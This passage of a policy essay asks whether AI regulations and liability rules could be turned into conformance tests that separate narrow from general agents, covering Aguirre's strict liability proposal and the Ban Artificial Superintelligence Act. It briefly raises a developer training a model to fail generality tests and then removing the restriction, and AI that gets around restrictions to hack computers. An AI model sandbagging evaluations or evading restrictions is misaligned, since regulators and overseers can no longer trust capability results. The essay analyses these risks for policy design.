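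The ruling only lifted a temporary order, and the case has gone back to the lower court. It also concerned an agent running on the customer's own machine. An agent that runs in its maker's data centre contacts the shop directly, and a court might treat that differently. Amazon can still forbid agents in its terms of service, though enforcing the terms could mean closing the accounts of paying customers.

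Even so, the case suggests that general agents would be hard to exclude with a protocol. A shop could require a certificate from every agent that connects to its MCP server, but the same agents, acting as their users' tools, could still use its website. Making the website harder for software to operate would also inconvenience people, especially blind customers who use screen readers. And Amazon was trying to keep out only one company's agent, which is easier than admitting narrow agents and refusing general ones.

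### Aguirre's liability proposal

A law could give companies a reason to certify their systems truthfully. One candidate is the strict liability that Aguirre proposes for systems with high autonomy, broad generality and superior intelligence, with safe harbours for more limited ones. Victims would only have to show that the system caused the harm, whereas negligence law usually also requires them to show that the developer was careless.

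Developers could have a large incentive to qualify for a safe harbour. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each year of causing $500 million of harm, so the expected harm is $5 million a year. If victims could prove carelessness in one case out of ten, the developer would expect to pay $500,000 a year under negligence law and $5 million under strict liability. A safe harbour that put the developer back under negligence law would save it an expected $4.5 million a year.

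A court can apply words such as "high" and "broad" because it looks at one system, after the harm, with the developer's records and expert witnesses available. A conformance test has to produce a result before anyone connects, so it would need a threshold for each property. Autonomy is particularly awkward to test because the user can often change it afterward.

The safe harbour would also reward developers whose systems did badly on a test of generality. A developer could train a model to fail at tasks outside its declared field, then remove the restriction for favoured customers. Strict liability would discourage this if courts treated such a system as general after an accident. Aguirre's definition may therefore work better as a standard for liability than as a test in a protocol.

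### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much harsher bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on 23 September 2026. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, it would permanently prohibit AI that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Sanders and Casar's own summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sets a lower threshold, covering systems that "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks. A system that is as good as a skilled professional at most office work, but no better, might be legal under Stan's description and illegal under the summary's.

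Violators of the bill described in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) could face up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti considered the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" in the next Congress against AI that repeatedly designs better AI.

The bill also prohibits systems with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six such traits, as Del Schlangen explains in a critical Reason article, *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). They include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to get around restrictions to hack into computers. The sponsors stated in their press release that today's models can already do both, so Schlangen concludes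 that the bill would outlaw AI that leading companies have already developed.

Separately, the bill would pause work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set rules. Some of these definitions would be easier to turn into a conformance test than others:

| Definition | Possible test | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| High autonomy (Aguirre) | Count the steps taken without approval | Users can change the settings later |
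| Broad generality (Aguirre) | Score the system on tasks from 50 occupations | Developers may gain from a low score |
| Superior intelligence (Aguirre) | Compare it with skilled people on the same tasks | Developers may gain from a low score |
| 10²⁵ training operations (the Act) | Add up the computation in the developer's records | It doesn't measure breadth |
| Can automate or greatly accelerate AI research (the Act) | Time research projects with and without the system | "Greatly" has no number attached |
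| Can get around restrictions to hack (the Act) | Let it attack protected test computers | Failure doesn't prove inability |

The word "greatly" is already hard to apply in practice. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and attributed most of the acceleration to using AI in research. Reason notes that people could debate whether a doubling is enough.

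The computation threshold is the closest to a usable test. A common estimate of a language model's training computation is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the limit, while 20 trillion tokens would put it over. A regulator could check the developer's records and sign a certificate, and any service could verify the signature before connecting. Aguirre also wants standardised measurement and reporting of computation, and expects enforcement to be feasible because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. But the test could pass a small general model distilled from a larger one and fail an enormous model trained only to forecast the weather.

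The precursor traits are an even worse guide to narrowness. A program that only designs better neural networks is a narrow service, and Drexler's model depends on such services to automate AI research, yet it could have the first trait on the list. A general agent that ran someone's errands competently but was too weak to help with research or hacking would have neither of the two traits described here.
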